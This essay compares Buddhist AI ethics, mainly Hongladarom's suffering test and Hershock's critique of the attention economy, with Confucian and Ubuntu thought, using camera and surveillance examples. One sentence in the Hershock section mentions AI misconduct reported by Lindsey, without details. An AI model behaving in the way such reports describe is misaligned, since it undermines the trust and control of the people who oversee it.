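Damien Keown argued in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992) that Aristotle offers the closest Western parallel to Buddhist ethics, because he and the Buddha both describe an ideal of human perfection. Amod Lele largely agrees in *Aristotelian vs Buddhist eudaimonia* (2020), since both traditions focus more on the character people cultivate than on separate actions. Charles Goodman defends the opposing, consequentialist view in *Consequentialism, Agent-Neutrality, and Mahāyāna Ethics* (2013). He relies heavily on Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk who thought compassionate people should break moral commitments when doing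 so would produce good results. According to *The Routledge Companion to Virtue Ethics*, a review in Metapsychology that covers a later essay by Goodman, he thinks Keown missed how far the Buddhist virtues are concerned with public consequences as well as personal growth.

Buddhist texts give Goodman considerable support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* quotes a passage in which Śāntideva says a bodhisattva does wrong by not causing a small pain to prevent a great one. It also quotes an early Pali text, from the scriptures that Thai Buddhists use, in which the Buddha tells his son Rāhula to avoid any action that would bring affliction on himself or others. The entry adds that most Buddhist authors say too little about their general theory for anyone to classify them.

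Consequentialists can value good character too, so bringing in self-cultivation does not settle the matter for Hongladarom. Character consequentialism holds that people should cultivate virtue largely because virtuous people reliably do good. Charles Fink (2013), in *The Cultivation of Virtue in Buddhist Ethics*, attributes this reading of Buddhism to Goodman and Barbra Clayton and argues against it. For Fink, a good deed is well-motivated, well-intentioned and wise. Giving a homeless person a coat on a cold night is good because of the compassion in it, even if it has no lasting effect on the giver. Giving whisky to a recovering alcoholic is foolish, however kind the motive. Fink also distinguishes what makes an act right from how people decide what to do, so a Buddhist can consider consequences when deciding without believing that they make an act right.

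Fink's distinction would let Hongladarom treat the suffering test for facial recognition as a way of deciding, and say that a deployment is right because of the wisdom and compassion of the people responsible for it. This would fit his remark in the Buddhistdoor essay that Western virtue ethics is closer to Buddhism than Kantian or utilitarian ethics is, but lacks a metaphysical theory such as emptiness to guide cultivation.

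The choice affects practical decisions. Suppose emotion-reading cameras make thousands of commuters slightly uneasy but detect a few cancers early. If Śāntideva's passage is the model, the operator should add up the suffering on each side and might have to install them. Hongladarom objected to such cameras because nobody had asked the commuters for consent, and his objection is easier to defend if respect for others is part of acting well. But a regulator can measure effects much more easily than motives. A company that installs cameras to find lost children and one that only wants the contract may submit identical applications, so a public rule will probably have to be based on results even if the ethics behind it is not.

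### The price of admission

Pak-Hang Wong's *Responsible Innovation for Decent Nonliberal Peoples* (2016) disputes the assumption that responsible innovation requires liberal democratic values. Wong uses the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a decent nonliberal state, which is not aggressive, secures some basic human rights and consults its members. If the assumption were true, such states either could not innovate responsibly or would have to adopt liberal values first. Wong finds it unwarranted to conclude that they cannot, since a decent state can take responsibility for technology in its own terms. Wong also argues that expecting these states to change their values by themselves is politically unrealistic, and that imposing liberal values on them is imperialistic.

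International standards can impose values indirectly. Wong calls them "the normative criteria for inclusion to the global network" because scientists and developers who do not comply lose access to collaborations and markets. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that even if liberals are willing to accommodate other traditions, people outside the West will probably have to do most of the arguing.

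Wong wrote before Hongladarom's book and does not discuss Buddhism, but his dilemma applies to any theory that people must accept in order to take part. If a global standard required developers to accept emptiness, a Muslim or Christian engineer would face the same choice as Wong's nonliberal state. Functional universality removes that requirement but leaves open who defines suffering. A board that followed the Buddhist analysis of craving might reject most advertising software, which many non-Buddhists consider harmless.

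The danger also depends on how much power an institution has to enforce its standard. The European Union can keep products out of a very large market, and no Buddhist institution has comparable power worldwide. But in Thailand, where Hongladarom says 95 percent of the population is Buddhist, a Buddhist standard could heavily burden the Muslim minority in the south.

Allowing every culture its own standard also carries risks. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020), Wong warns that malicious actors can appeal to local culture to dismiss privacy or justify state intervention, though he also argues that a human rights approach must take cultural values into account. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), Coeckelbergh describes the opposite risk, that non-Western countries may regard existing ethics and regulation as colonialism by other means.

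Hongladarom faces both risks in his own country. He says the diversity of guidelines should be celebrated, and he explains Thailand's competitiveness principle sympathetically. But if a Thai company defended an exploitative app by saying it made the economy more competitive, he would need a reason to overrule the ministry's first principle. The suffering test gives him one if he is willing to apply it to a culture that ranks its values differently.

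## How does his approach compare with Hershock's and with Confucian and Ubuntu ethics?

Hongladarom looks for an account of suffering that can hold in every culture. Peter Hershock, who also works from Buddhist sources, thinks nobody should try to write a single global ethics for AI. He directs the Asian Studies Development Program at the East-West Center in Honolulu, and his main work on the subject is *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021).

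### Hershock's predicament

Hershock distinguishes tools from technologies in a passage that Ernest Ng, the head of a Buddhist charity, quotes in an article for Buddhistdoor. Tools are "built and localizable". A phone is a tool, and its owner can leave it in a drawer. A technology is a whole system of materials and practices, together with the values built into it. The technology around the phone includes the network, the advertisers who pay for the apps and the manager who expects a reply at ten in the evening. The manager still expects that reply when the phone is in the drawer, which is why Hershock writes that "we do not build or use technologies, we participate in them".

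In *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* (2020), Hershock also separates problems from predicaments. People can solve a problem because they agree on what would count as a solution. In a predicament, their own values conflict. Parents who track a teenager's phone want the child to be safe but also to learn to manage alone, and a more accurate tracker serves the first wish but works against the second. He thinks people can't solve a predicament but can "resolve" it by understanding the conflict and committing to values that clash less.

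In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025), Hershock applies this to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. He argues that even fully aligned systems would amplify the conflicts among the things people want. This is a good argument against treating alignment as sufficient, but it doesn't make the technical problem less urgent. In 2020 he called the threat from artificial general intelligence "a long distant worry", which is harder to believe given the misconduct by AI systems that Lindsey reports.

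Hershock's own worry is the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention online and selling access to it. He starts from Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that a wealth of information creates a shortage of attention. Newspapers and broadcasters sold attention in bulk by showing everyone the same advertisement. Online services record how each person responds and use this to choose what that person sees next, so their users are both customers and unpaid producers of training data. *Valuing Intelligence*, a handout for one of his talks, gives the example of Netflix, whose algorithm has about 90 seconds to get a subscriber to pick a film before they go elsewhere. The handout puts the algorithm's value at $1 billion a year.

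The largest services tend to keep growing because a network becomes more attractive to join as it expands and offers more people to reach. This is not true of a hierarchy, where newcomers start further from the top as it expands. Hershock reported in a 2020 article that Google and Facebook took 83 percent of all new online advertising revenue, and three Chinese companies took another 15 percent.

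Hershock explains the harm through karma, which he takes to mean that people's lasting patterns of values, intentions and actions shape what they later experience. He argues that to get better at getting what we want, we must get better at wanting, so we are never satisfied for long. A service that learns to satisfy each wish faster speeds up this cycle, even though nobody forces people to use it and many enjoy it. Governments can use the same data to shape citizens, and Hershock describes "arranged marriages between the attention economy and the surveillance state".

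He expects this to end in an "ethical singularity", a point after which people can no longer correct their course. In *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (2022), a conversation with Theodoor Richard, he put it perhaps ten to twenty years away. He doesn't say there how to measure its approach, so the forecast is hard to test.

Hershock's main remedy is training attention, traditionally through meditation. Buddhists distinguish attention caught by the surface of things from attention that a person directs and sustains. Hershock thinks freedom of intention depends on the second kind, since people who cannot control what they notice have little control over what they come to want. He also proposes collective measures, and the last two chapters of his book cover data governance and education. In AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*, he recommends "digital fasting"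 and "data strikes", in which many people withhold their data at once to force political change.

His account of networks suggests that such strikes would be hard to organise. Someone who leaves a messaging service loses touch with friends, while the company loses almost nothing, so each person has a reason to wait for others to leave first. Hershock accepts that personal discipline cannot fix the attention economy. But he says more about what kind of people could resist it than about how enough of them would come to act together.

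### Two uses of Buddhism

Hongladarom published a 14-page review of Hershock's book, *A Review of Buddhism and Intelligent Technology*, in the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics* in 2022. In 2024 both men presented at the same conference in Taipei and wrote for the same essay series. Hershock cites nothing by Hongladarom in his 2020 article or in the conversation with Richard, so the differences described here come from comparing their writings, not from any argument Hershock has had with him.

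Hongladarom would ask whether a video app increases dukkha, even if it works exactly as its engineers intended and its users say they love it. Because dukkha includes craving and restlessness, he could condemn the app as firmly as Hershock does. But he would be judging that particular product, and a better one might pass. Hershock would think a better product could do more harm, because it would satisfy each wish sooner and produce the next one. He blames the values that the company and its users share, such as convenience and endless choice.

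Hongladarom and Hershock also differ on who must change. Hongladarom demands the most from developers and lawmakers, and a user could benefit from their good conduct without training her own mind. Hershock thinks users must change too. According to AI & Faith, he assigns much of the blame to companies and governments but holds that nothing can happen without people's willing engagement. That seems too strong for someone who has to use a government app to claim a pension. It also fits badly with his view that the line between choice and compulsion is disappearing online, since people who have lost much of their freedom to choose can hardly bear an equal share of the blame.

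Hongladarom takes from Buddhism an ideal that guides rules. Hershock told Richard that in the Zen tradition enlightenment is "not something to attain or get" but something people show in how they relate to others. Hershock reads *kuśala*, often translated as "wholesome", to mean virtuosity. On this reading, people should keep raising the standard of good conduct, just as a great violinist raises the standard for later violinists. Someone who thinks this way would distrust a fixed picture of perfect technology. But Hongladarom uses his ideal mainly as a direction, so an engineer who followed either thinker would always have something left to improve.

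Hongladarom and Hershock disagree more about global ethics. Hongladarom wants common ground. Hershock calls universality one of "the great myths of modernity" and wants an "ethical ecosystem", in which Confucians, liberals, Muslims and Buddhists would use their differences to improve one another's conduct. He contrasts this with a zoo, where many species live side by side but do nothing for one another. A committee with one member from each religion could easily have the same problem.

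The ecosystem comparison is attractive, but real ecosystems include predators. A regulator who must approve or ban a product by a deadline also needs a ruling, which Hongladarom's suffering test offers. Hershock could fairly reply that every ethical system has blind spots, and that a single test would impose one system's blind spots on everybody.

Hongladarom and Hershock also give different weight to existing AI ethics codes. Hongladarom would keep most of their contents, whereas Hershock argues in Buddhistdoor's *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology* that AI ethics has to extend far beyond privacy, transparency and accountability. For example, a company could keep its feed's data private, explain every recommendation and name a person responsible for the feed, and the feed could still leave users unable to read a book for an hour.

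### A manifesto they both signed

These differences have not stopped them from working together. Both co-wrote *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (2025), a manifesto with more than fifty authors, led by Gunter Bombaerts and Tom Hannes. The manifesto cites Hershock's book and a 2011 work by Hongladarom side by side as successful applications of Buddhism to AI. It also cites Hongladarom's 2020 book, among other works, for the idea that people are moral subjects within a "socio-technical system". Hershock also co-wrote *A Middle Path for AI Ethics?* (2025), an introduction to an issue of the journal *Theology and Science*, with Jane Compson, Mark Graves and Nikki Mirghafori.

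Bombaerts and colleagues compare a 2001 business book that treats attention as a resource for companies to capture with a December 2023 European Parliament resolution that treats it as an individual right. They call protections like the resolution's indispensable but "merely defensive", because its drafters object only to companies interfering with the ideal of easy gratification and never question the ideal itself. In their manifesto, they ask designers to help people notice and relieve suffering. The manifesto keeps individual rights, so it is compatible with Hongladarom's appeal to consent in his objection to emotion-reading cameras.

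The paper by Bombaerts and colleagues is less compatible with Hongladarom's use of the meditation app as a model of functional universality. They object to reducing Buddhism to calm, non-judgmental awareness. In the eightfold path, the Buddha's programme of training, mindfulness comes with "right effort", which means constantly judging whether a state of mind is wholesome. They warn that mindfulness without this moral setting can lead people to accept the social causes of suffering. An app that helps a warehouse worker tolerate an impossible quota would trouble them even though it works as intended. Hongladarom may not endorse every line of a text with so many signatories, but he would have to say which practices can safely be separated from their Buddhist setting.

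### Confucian roles

Confucians, like Buddhists, think people depend on one another. Buddhists use this interdependence to loosen a person's attachment to the self, while Confucians describe people through particular roles, such as daughter, teacher or official. Each role has duties, and Confucians think people improve by fulfilling their roles better rather than by ceasing to identify with them. Ritual, from funerals to greeting a guest, trains people to feel what their roles require.

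Qin Zhu and co-authors (2020) draw on Confucian ethics to argue that a robot should object when someone asks it to do wrong, partly because the objection can help that person grow morally. Suppose a supervisor tells a warehouse robot to ignore a blocked fire exit. Hongladarom's test would favour speaking up, since a fire could kill people. A Confucian would also care about who may rebuke whom, and how. In the *Analects*, Confucius advises children to remonstrate with their parents gently and to stay respectful if the parents won't listen. A robot's role isn't obvious. It might be the supervisor's subordinate or its manufacturer's representative, and a fitting rebuke would sound different in each case.

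David Gunkel, who later edited the handbook containing Hongladarom's 2024 chapter, responded to Zhu's paper in the year it appeared. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) describes how he explored the overlap between Confucianism and his own social-relational view that a robot's moral status depends on how people relate to it, not on its inner properties. If a family treated a household robot as a member, Gunkel would have a reason to grant it some moral standing, while Lin, who denies robots moral status, would not. Under Hongladarom's suffering test alone, only the family's feelings about the robot would count.

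Pak-Hang Wong also edited *Harmonious Technology* (2021), a collection on Confucian ethics of technology, with Tom Xiaowei Wang. Harmony in this tradition does not have to mean obedience. In an ancient Chinese chronicle, the minister Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup in which the cook balances different ingredients. He says that a minister who merely agrees with his ruler is like someone seasoning water with water. An official who used "harmony" to silence complaints about surveillance would ignore this older meaning.

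Hershock draws on Confucian thought, and one chapter of his book combines Confucian conduct with Socratic reasoning and Buddhist consciousness. But he doubts that Chinese efforts to define humane AI through traditional Confucian ethics will be enough, and he has the same doubt about the main Western theories, because none of these ethics was developed in response to new technology. The same doubt applies to Buddhism, which is at least as old, and Hershock accepts that no existing framework is sufficient.

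### Ubuntu and personhood

Ubuntu is a southern African tradition in which one becomes a person through other persons. Sabelo Mhlambi proposed it as a framework for governing AI in a 2020 Harvard discussion paper. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), he wants AI to serve human dignity as well as social progress and harmony. People need one another's recognition to count as persons, so an AI system would need similar recognition to count as one. But people are free to act well or badly, and the systems they build may reflect either.

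For Hongladarom, relationships matter largely because seeing interdependence weakens selfishness and so helps to end suffering. In Ubuntu ethics, living well with others is itself the goal. A hermit who had lost all craving would have reached the goal of the Buddhist path, but by Ubuntu standards the hermit might have given up much of what makes a human being a person.

In a talk summarised by Connor Wright in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who has developed Ubuntu into a moral theory, discusses whether to save one's mother or a stranger. Metz says that the long-standing communal tie gives a person reason to save the mother. He shows that Ubuntu often supports the same intuitions as utilitarian and Kantian ethics for different reasons, but does not claim that it is better. Compassion as Hongladarom understands it extends equally to the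 mother and the stranger, so he would need a further argument for saving the mother. He might say that children who abandon their parents cause more suffering in the long run, but most children would find that an odd reason to save their mother.

Partiality raises its own difficulty for AI, because an ambulance service should not send help first to the dispatcher's relatives. Metz's theory could allow for such impartiality, since public officials have ties to the whole community. Like Hongladarom, Metz rejects utilitarianism, as in his 2021 chapter "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility".

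*Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a simple version of the Ubuntu standard, that right actions connect people and wrong ones separate them. It proposes using the standard to supplement the utilitarian and individualist approaches common in AI ethics, and argues that current ways of building AI strengthen existing power structures. This simple version needs qualification, because a gang connects its members closely, and a court that protects a woman from a violent husband separates two people for good reason. Metz's emphasis on *harmonious* relationships helps exclude such cases.

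### One camera, four judgments

Suppose a home for people with dementia wants cameras that recognise residents and alert staff when one walks out at night. Of these thinkers, only Hongladarom has published a rule for facial recognition, so the other three judgments here are extrapolations from general principles.

Hongladarom's rule has circulated in a stronger and a weaker version. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) quotes both his demand that any ethical use of AI "must strive to decrease pain and suffering" and a principle that requires an application's supporters to show only that it does no harm. A payment camera that saves shoppers ten seconds might meet the weaker requirement and fail the stronger one. The care home could probably meet both, because a resident who wanders out in January may die. Consent would still be difficult, since many residents could not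 understand what they were agreeing to.

Hershock would probably ask what happens to the night nurse. She used to walk the corridors and notice who was restless, but once the cameras are installed she may sit at a desk and wait for an alarm. He wants technology to support skilled human practices, and warns that it often supplements them first and replaces them later. He might accept the cameras if the nurse kept her rounds. He would probably object to the payment camera more than Hongladarom would, because it makes buying things even easier.

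A Confucian could consider how the residents' children respond to the system. A son might use the alerts to learn when his father is frightened and come to sit with him, or he might decide that the cameras have made his visits unnecessary. The father could be equally safe in both cases, but the son would be fulfilling his role only in the first. This gives the home a reason to involve families in how it uses the system, which it would miss if it only counted injuries.

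Under Ubuntu ethics, much would depend on what happens after the alert. If a nurse goes out and walks back with the resident, the camera has brought two people together. If the door locks automatically when the camera recognises a resident's face, the system keeps people apart, even if it prevents more falls. A follower of Ubuntu would consider that isolation wrong in itself. Hongladarom could also oppose the lock because confinement causes distress, but he would have to weigh that distress against the falls prevented.

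The approaches differ most when a community and a minority within it want different things. A town might vote overwhelmingly for police cameras that often misidentify members of a small ethnic group. Someone could misuse Confucian or African ideas of harmony to tell the minority to accept the vote. Yan Ying's soup analogy and Mhlambi's insistence on dignity both count against that reading. Hongladarom has the more direct objection, because his principle of inclusiveness protects the minority. Hershock would want the minority's objections to change what the majority thinks it needs. That would be admirable, but it might take too long to help an innocent person who is already a suspect.

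### "Relational" as a label

Writers on AI often group such traditions together. The United Nations framework mentions Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto ethics in a single phrase, and *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) presents Ubuntu as a case of relational ethics, which gives relationships priority over abstract rationality. The label "relational" identifies a shared complaint that many AI guidelines are based only on what separate individuals are owed. But if a company promised to make its products "relational", it would be unclear whether it meant to reduce craving, respect family duties or strengthen a community.

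The label "non-Western" is even less informative, because Gunkel's relational view is Western and Hershock includes Western communitarianism among the traditions he wants in his ecosystem. Within African philosophy, scholars also dispute the contrast between individualistic and relational ethics. Andanda and Düwell call it "contestable" in the title of a 2024 article that *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) lists in its references.

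*Automating Ambiguity* objects to careless borrowing. It notes that a web search for "ubuntu" brings up a Linux operating system, and criticises the software's name for reducing a centuries-old way of life to a slogan. A guideline that used the word merely to mean "cooperative" would be similarly reductive.

Confucians and Buddhists in China both believed that people exist through their relationships, but they disagreed for centuries about whether a son should leave home to become a monk. Confucian critics accused monks of abandoning their parents and leaving no children to honour the ancestors. The monks' defenders replied that a monk could help his parents more by seeking liberation for everyone.
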